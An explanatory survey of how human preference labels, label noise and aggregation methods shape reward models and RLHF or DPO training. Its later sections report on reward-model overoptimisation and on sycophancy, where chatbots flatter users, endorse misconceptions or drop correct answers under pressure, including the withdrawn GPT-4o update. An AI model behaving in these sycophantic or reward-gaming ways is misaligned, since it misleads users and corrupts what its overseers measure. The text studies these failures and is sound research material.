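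Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 units. Mentioning it gains users an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so that response scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. This difference in scores would be the same whether the low-income students gained two units or two thousand.

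Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always recover the ranking of responses by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited labels, because populations that care to very different degrees can give identical answers. They also find that the scores do rank responses by average value if differences between people act like random noise of the same kind on every response. The Pell Grant violates this condition because people's views of it vary far more than their views of an ordinary tip about essays. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that counting intensity would also be risky, because a small group with extreme preferences could then decide what everyone gets.

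### Random and systematic errors

Some labels don't match what the annotator would have chosen on careful reading. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe this as a two-stage process in which a person forms a preference and something then reverses the label with probability ε. If a share p of people truly prefer A, the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

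When the chance ε of a flipped label is the same for every pair, the errors are random. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 20% of labels are flipped, then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels favour A. The gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

| Labels flipped at random | Labels for A if 90% prefer it | Score gap | Labels for A if 60% prefer it | Score gap |
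|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Random flips move every share closer to 50%, but not past it if fewer than half of the labels flip. A developer can therefore compensate by buying more labels. At a 20% flip rate, detecting a slight preference with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many labels as with no flips.

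Systematic errors depend on what the responses are like. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both, but 30% of annotators skip the reading and always pick the longer one. Only the other 70% express a real preference, so the shorter answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the labels. Its score should be 0.41 points higher than the longer answer's, but it comes out 0.32 points lower. The order reverses once more than a sixth of annotators take this shortcut. As with errors that annotators miss, more labels don't help, and the labels look the same as if everyone had read both answers carefully and 42% had preferred the shorter one.

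Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two kinds of error in simulations where they knew the true preferences. Each response's score was a weighted sum of its features, and they reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature that had no bearing on the true preference. They then measured the angle between the true and fitted weights. With all the flips corrected, the angle averaged about 9 degrees. With the standard loss, it was 22 degrees under random flips and 34 under feature-dependent ones. Correcting for the overall flip rate left both angles almost unchanged. Of the methods tested on the feature-dependent flips, their own did best, but it reduced the angle only from 34 degrees to 32.

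### Three answers and two groups

Scores can also misrepresent people who make no errors. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a week of dinners. Answer A is a bare list, B is a list with a line of explanation for each dish, and C is a long essay. Among annotators, 60% want brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want explanation and rank them B, C, A.

The bare list (A) wins 60% of the votes against each of the other two. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the list with explanations (B) ranks first.

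| Comparison | Actual share for the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Three scores can't reproduce these percentages, because the odds in the middle column don't multiply as the model requires. Training instead finds scores whose predicted win shares add up to each answer's actual total. Against the other two answers, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons on average, and B wins 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. An answer with more total wins must get a higher score, so B's unanimous win over the essay puts it ahead of A, even though most people prefer A to B.

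Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, given unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs and no constraint on the score of each response. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. It can fail to rank first an option that beats every other head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats as a known failure of the method.

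A developer who can ship only one style might reasonably prefer B, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of annotators rank A last. It is more troubling that including C, the essay, changes whether A or B wins. Without C, A would have led B by 0.41 points. The result also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C, A comes first again. A developer can therefore change which of two responses scores higher by changing which responses annotators see, even if nobody's taste changes.

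In an election, the candidates are fixed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as data collection continues. After some training, the model may never write anything like the essay, but old comparisons with essays will still influence the ranking of the two lists.

Under the Borda count, annotators can also get a result they prefer by answering tactically. If the 60% who like the bare list pretended to prefer the essay to the list with explanations, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. A hired annotator has little reason to do this, but someone who wants to influence a public chatbot might. Randomly flipped labels don't change the order of the three answers, because they pull every total towards the middle in the same proportion.

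### Hidden context

In the dinner example, the reward model would do better if its input included each annotator's group. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This could be the annotator's identity, the instructions she was following, the day of the week, or a momentary lapse.

The researchers tested a case where they knew the hidden context. For half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without labels showing which instruction applied to each comparison. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

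| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time. A harmful answer does what the user asked, unlike a refusal, so the two instructions favour opposite responses, and a single score has to be some average of the two. That average may be acceptable for most requests but too lenient towards dangerous ones.

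Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version predicts an average and a spread, as in a bell curve, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels. A response that some annotators would love and others would reject should get a wide range, and the developer can then judge it by the bottom of that range instead of the average. When the researchers used the score that each response had a 1% chance of falling below, the first version preferred the harmful response on 20.3% of jailbreaks and the second on 13.4%. When they used the averages, the rates were 30.5% and 32.1%. Using the low score instead of the average reduced accuracy on helpfulness by two points for the first version and not at all for the second.

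The ranges also give a rough measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than the spread within each response's range. For the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, since the mixture had the lowest share each time. But 0.53 was the value for the mixture in one version and for the unmixed harmlessness labels in the other, so the measure is useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model, while a single value means little.

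### Scores on contested pairs

A good reward model should score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they don't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whose study of why annotators disagree appeared earlier, checked whether this happens. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

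One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1–5 ratings from the combined annotations. On pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, about 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. It fell to 0.86 only on pairs that most annotators considered tied.

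Training the Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's, lowered its confidence on both agreed pairs and ties. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. A small gap between two responses' scores still did not help identify contested pairs, even though evenly split labels should pull that gap towards zero. The AUC was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

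The difficulty is partly that a gap of zero has two meanings. Everyone may find the responses about equal, or half may strongly prefer each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate these cases with a reward model that predicts an average and a spread for each response. They treat the difference between two scores as a random draw that determines an annotator's answer:

- a tie if the difference is less than 0.5 either way
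- a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5
- a significant preference if it is 1.5 or more

Two pairs of responses can have the same average difference, zero, but different spreads. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, about 68% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% will call the pair a tie and 62% will have a significant preference, half of them for each response. Binary labels would split evenly in both cases, so the model needs the graded answers, including ties, to distinguish them.

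| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUC for contested pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUC for contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, without strength or ties | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, with strength and ties | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
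| Probability of each 1–5 rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset had an AUC about 0.16 higher than a single-score model. The version that ignored ties and strength of preference, which follows the bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, was much worse at predicting which response people preferred.

An AUC of 0.615 is still modest. A developer using this model to pick the more contested of two pairs would be wrong nearly four times in ten. Some of those errors may come from the labels rather than the model, since only four people judged each MultiPref pair and another four might have divided differently.

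Even a rough detector can be useful. The researchers applied the rating-based model to WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades chatbots' answers, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a questionable request and others refused, and the judge always preferred those that complied. On six underspecified prompts, a chatbot asked the user to clarify, and the judge preferred a different answer five times. A developer who relied on these prompts would be measuring how well a chatbot matches the judge's preferences on questions that divide people.

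### What random noise costs a trained model

The calculations so far concern scores. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect a trained policy. To know which labels were wrong, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human labels and treated its preferences as the truth. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they sorted into four pairs for the reward model to label. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the smaller model on the full set with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing helpful conversations. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the same model before DPO.

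Researchers corrupted the labels in three ways. The first reversed labels at random. The second made reversals more likely when the two true scores were close, as one would expect when people compare similar responses. The third added random errors to the scores before comparing them. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same damage.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong but made the model worse at 50%. The flip formula may explain why the losses grow. It multiplies a pair's margin over an even split by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 at 10% noise, 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. Going from 10% to 20% noise therefore removes a quarter of the remaining margin, while going from 40% to 50%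 removes all of it.

Later papers tend to quote the steepest part of this curve. Xu, Ye and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that 10% more flipped labels can reduce performance by 30%, but don't mention that this happens only when the labels are already close to useless. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time. If all their disagreement came from random slips, the earlier calculation gives an error rate of about 16%, which is on the flatter part of the curve.

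Gao and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help in general and sometimes hurt. Discarding pairs with close true scores helped a good deal against the two kinds of noise that concentrate on such pairs, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against purely random flips. The filter used the large model's scores, which the experiment defined as the true scores. A developer would have to estimate closeness from an imperfect reward model, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

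None of the three kinds of noise systematically favoured longer, more confident or better-formatted responses, so the finding that the type of noise hardly matters shouldn't be extended to annotators who share a shortcut, such as picking the longer response. Xu, Ye and colleagues provide some evidence about such cases by reversing labels according to features such as the responses' length. They used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model on HH Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses differ sharply in style. With the original labels, a model judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 87% of the time. With 10% of the labels reversed, it preferred them 34% of the time.

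That is a far larger loss than Gao and colleagues found at any comparable noise level. But the experiment didn't include random flips on the same data, so the unusual dataset could be responsible for part of the loss. On UltraFeedback, the same procedure had a smaller and less regular effect. The win rate fell from 67% to 56% as flips rose to 20%, then recovered to about 64% at 30% and 40%. The model's ability to predict the original labels declined throughout, so the win rate evidently doesn't track that ability.

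### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If a developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula used in robust DPO, or rDPO:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε)

L(a, b) is the ordinary DPO loss when a is the winner. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true labels. It cannot identify which labels are wrong, and it magnifies chance variation. At a 30% flip rate, the loss for the stated winner has a weight of 1.75 and the loss for the opposite label has a weight of −0.75. At 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about the true preferences.

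Newer methods treat each label separately, using the policy's own scoring of the pair as evidence. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates how far each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, and mixes three losses accordingly. Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability weight. They tested both methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, reversing some labels at random. They used a reward model to compare the results with those of ordinary DPO trained on the unaltered labels, so 50% means the two were equally good.

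| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

So the decline that Gao and colleagues measured isn't inevitable, at least for random flips below 30%. But both new methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers reversed no labels, so correcting the added errors can't fully explain their advantage. The original labels may already contain errors, or the methods may be better suited to this model and judge.

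The corrections were also imprecise. Luo and colleagues' method reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance would produce. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests, with an AUC of 0.73 when 20% of labels were reversed. On MultiPref, however, their method hardly distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones, giving the tie option an average weight of 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they diverged. *CompassDPO* (2026) found less stability than other tests. Every method got worse as more labels in a safety dataset were randomly flipped, though models trained with robust losses got worse more slowly than those trained with ordinary DPO.

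Systematic flips are harder to correct, and the most impressive result comes from a favourable test. The method of Xu, Ye and colleagues learns which features make a reversal likely. With 40% of HH Golden's labels reversed, it predicted the original labels 98.8% of the time, against 58.6% for ordinary DPO. However, the researchers had generated the reversals with the same kind of formula the method uses, and they gave the method length, one of the features in that formula. Researchers don't have a list of the features behind real annotators' shortcuts. A method that can use length to treat labels as errors might also discard the real preferences of people who like detailed answers.

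Any method can infer only so much from one label. Luo and colleagues calculate the limit for someone who knows the true score gap d and initially considers the label equally likely to be correct or reversed. Their best guess about whether the label is reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for the pair where 73 people in 100 prefer the same response.

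## What training does to small biases in the labels

Even sincere, careful labellers can favour answers that look organised or agree with the user. These biases are often small, but training can amplify them at two stages. The reward model may give an easily recognised feature more weight than people do, and the policy then learns to write responses with a lot of that feature.

### Cues that reward models overweight

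Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the first effect for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any general side effect of rewriting applied to both. In one example, adding jargon turns a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

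For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs. All four models were trained on Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets. Their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the reward models tended to favour having more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people, on average, slightly disliked it (−0.12).

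List formatting was the exception. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about one pair in eight. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not necessarily an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model is likely to learn even the smaller bias, because jargon is easier to detect than accuracy. If expert answers in the data tend to be both accurate and technical, a model that can't detect accuracy will attribute some of accuracy's effect on the labels to jargon.

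Part of the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 may come from how the rewritten pairs were made and judged. The people who judged them had not supplied the training labels, and they had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more critically. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature is more noticeable when everything else in the pair is held fixed. The comparison shows that these reward models give the features the wrong weight, but not exactly how much training amplified the biases in their labels.

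### When a higher score means a worse response

Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. The responses usually improve at first, because the score is accurate in many respects. Past some point they get worse while the score continues to rise, which is called overoptimisation.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced the human annotators with a model because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised responses against one of the smaller models and tracked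 how the gold model scored them. The labels contained no slips or disagreements, so any decline in the gold score came from imperfect learning.

They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The change in the gold score, R, followed a simple curve for each:

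best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a describes how fast responses improve at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

Take best-of-n with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The curve peaks at d = a/2b = 2, where R is 0.8. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d can be converted into a number of samples:

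| Samples per prompt | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| About 147 | 2 | 0.8 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.6 |

Someone who saw only the small reward model's score would think the 22,000 samples had produced the best response yet. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both raised the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same divergence. Although the KL penalty is part of the standard objective, it brought no measurable improvement over stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

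They also considered whether random error in the scores could explain the decline. If a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, then true quality still rises, but only half as much as the score. Since the gold score fell, the errors must have been of some other kind, such as ones that grow as responses become less like those the annotators compared.

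*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. A quadratic in d fit about as well, and adding a correction for length didn't prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of labels without finding an explicit law for its effect. More labels should therefore delay the peak, but developers have no formula for how many to buy.

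Models supplied the judgments behind both sets of curves, the gold judge for one and GPT-4 for the other. The evidence from human judges is older and more limited. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from policies trained harder and harder against an early reward model, and the summaries improved and then got worse. That supports the general shape of the curves, but it doesn't show that the constants predict how soon human annotators would judge the outputs to be getting worse.

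### How a slight majority becomes near-certainty

Even a perfect reward model, which would prevent overoptimisation, would not preserve a division of opinion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard objective can turn a divided preference into near-certainty for one side, which the paper calls preference collapse. In the simplest case, 51% of people prefer one answer, the reward model scores that answer slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty gives it every time.

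The KL penalty softens this without removing it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of people prefer A to B, the score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

odds of writing A = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is again the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the starting model is equally likely to write either response. Its last two rows use the tilts that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for jargon and lists.

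| Share of labels for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 54.4% | 54% | 59% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 65.5% | 66% | 78% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

With β at 0.1, a 54.4% preference for jargon makes the policy choose the technical wording 85% of the time between two otherwise equal responses. This calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 54.4% preference accurately.

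The policy matches people's preferences only when β is 1, and then only because the starting model was neutral. If the model had started by writing A 20% of the time and 60% of people preferred A, the trained policy would write it 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the penalty passes on the starting model's biases. They add that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family doesn't fix this, and that stopping early doesn't fully fix it, because the objective has the wrong target.

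They tested this on two language models by measuring the divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. Standard training left a divergence of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Adding a penalty designed to make the policy match those preferences reduced the divergence to 1.57 and 0.68, so the choice of objective accounts for some of the mismatch but evidently not all of it.

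Collapse is sometimes desirable. If 90% of annotators prefer the correct answer to a sum, a chatbot should not give the wrong one a tenth of the time. Collapse does harm when the minority has a legitimate taste, or when the majority's preference comes from a bias. It also adds to the narrowing that typicality bias would cause, since that bias would widen the score gap itself. The calculation assumes an ideal policy choosing between two texts, whereas real responses differ in many ways at once and training only approximates the optimum.

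### Sycophancy in the labels

The same steps can make a model sycophantic, so that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to mark 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these marks correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

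No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the strongest effects, though its rank depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The labels therefore reward both, and when the two conflict, the choice depends on the pair of responses being compared.

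*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a more recent analysis, narrows the claim. It graded responses from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. For example, a response should agree with a user who is right about a medicine's side effects, but simply counting how often the more agreeable response wins would include that label as evidence of flattery.

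### Sycophancy in the reward model

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores true replies above replies that agree with a misconception. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and scored replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of this may be a reasonable penalty for unexplained answers, because the correction usually scored higher when it included an explanation. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic reply still scored above the explained correction 45% of the time.

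Crowdworkers without internet access who judged similar pairs also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't written the prompts, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. However, the sycophantic replies were unusually strong because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ran a broader test on publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The reward models discouraged sycophancy on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

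Reward models don't always exaggerate people's liking for agreement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, reward models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Language models acting as judges favoured it about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%. These pairs mostly tested effusive agreement with opinions, while Shapira and colleagues tested agreement with factual errors, so the two results are compatible.

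### From the score to the behaviour

Shapira and colleagues prove that, for the ideal policy, training increases agreement with a false claim exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the correcting ones, among the replies the starting model would write. A small difference in the score r can have a large effect. If a feature raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, the corresponding score gap is 0.24. With β at 0.1, a gap of that size in favor of agreeing takes a model that initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time to 74%. A model that is surer of its facts and initially agrees only 1% of the time rises to 10%.

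The example assumes that the replies are otherwise equal, but a correction usually gets some credit for being true. The exponential also gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering replies with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

To test the prediction, the researchers divided their prompts by whether the reward model scored agreeing replies higher, then applied best-of-n sampling. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The policy stayed the same throughout, so the reward model's scores must have caused the change.

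Optimizing against a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy overall. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 responses, the chosen responses deferred less often to wrong answers that users suggested and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and gave warmer feedback on work that users said they liked. It already had both habits when reinforcement learning began. The researchers also made a less sycophantic judge by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the same reward model scored. Selecting responses with this version consistently produced less sycophancy, so the original reward model left in some sycophancy that a better one would have removed.

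### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which it acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

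A small change in how much the votes count can change which reply training favors. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a frank one, while a model trained on the votes scores it 0.5 points above. If the votes count half as much as the main signal, the flattering reply is 0.05 points behind overall. If they count 0.7 times as much, it is 0.05 points ahead, and training favors it.

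OpenAI's checks before the release had some of the same weakness, because a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a trial of whether users like it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues write that OpenAI, in its reports, blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals. That explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had evidence that outsiders lack. But it changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that removed only the votes, so it is unknown how much of the effect they caused.

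### Separating the labels from other causes

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, which allows a more direct check. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three of these models abandon a correct answer under pressure, agree with a user's stated opinion, and avoid challenging someone who asks for personal advice. The figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

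| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
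| Agrees with an opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Avoids challenging the user | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Avoids challenging the user | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues stress that models had at least 92% of their later score before preference training began, but that ratio sometimes understates how much the stage mattered. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points between the end of pretraining and the end of preference training, and more than a third of the gain (7.2 points) came from preference training. In most cases, the larger change came earlier. OLMo 3's biggest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning on automatically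 checked answers.

The researchers also identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and used it to score the training data. The supervised examples scored about as high on average as the preference data in two of the three models, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone. Within the preference data, chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three models, which is consistent with a bias toward agreement in the labels.

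Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about sycophancy partly because they measured two different behaviours. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model in the study already did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The second is giving up an answer when the user objects without offering a reason. Pretrained models rarely did this, and every model with further training did it more often.

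The models began giving in to objections during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, this was most common at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it became more common at every stage. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the recipe. These models were mostly small (7 to 8 billion parameters in the main experiments), so the results may not carry over to commercial models.

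Comparing training stages also can't fully isolate the effect of human labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the supervised examples came from other chatbots that had already had preference training, so the labels used to train one model may influence another that learns from its outputs. Much of the preference data for open models like these also consists of pairs that language models wrote or judged, so a small effect at that stage is weak evidence about labels from people.

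A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts and responses and change only who labeled the responses. It could test a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that labels from people who wrote the prompts themselves, as in PRISM, produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators.

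## Repairing and supplementing the labels

Changing who labels the responses is one of several remedies, and the right one depends on what is wrong with the labels. Asking the same people again helps if their answers are unstable, but it won't remove a firmly held preference or reveal an error they would miss again.

### Checking whether answers are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that annotators contradicted themselves, recommend building consistency checks into the labelling. Developers would repeat some items in a later session, reword others, swap the order of the two responses, and ask several questions about the same value. An annotator's score on repeated items is the share she answers the same way both times. For a choice between two responses, guessing would produce a score near 0.5.

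Developers can also let annotators say that they have no preference. Survey researchers have found that answers change substantially when people can reply "I don't know". As with ties, this yields fewer usable labels for the same money.

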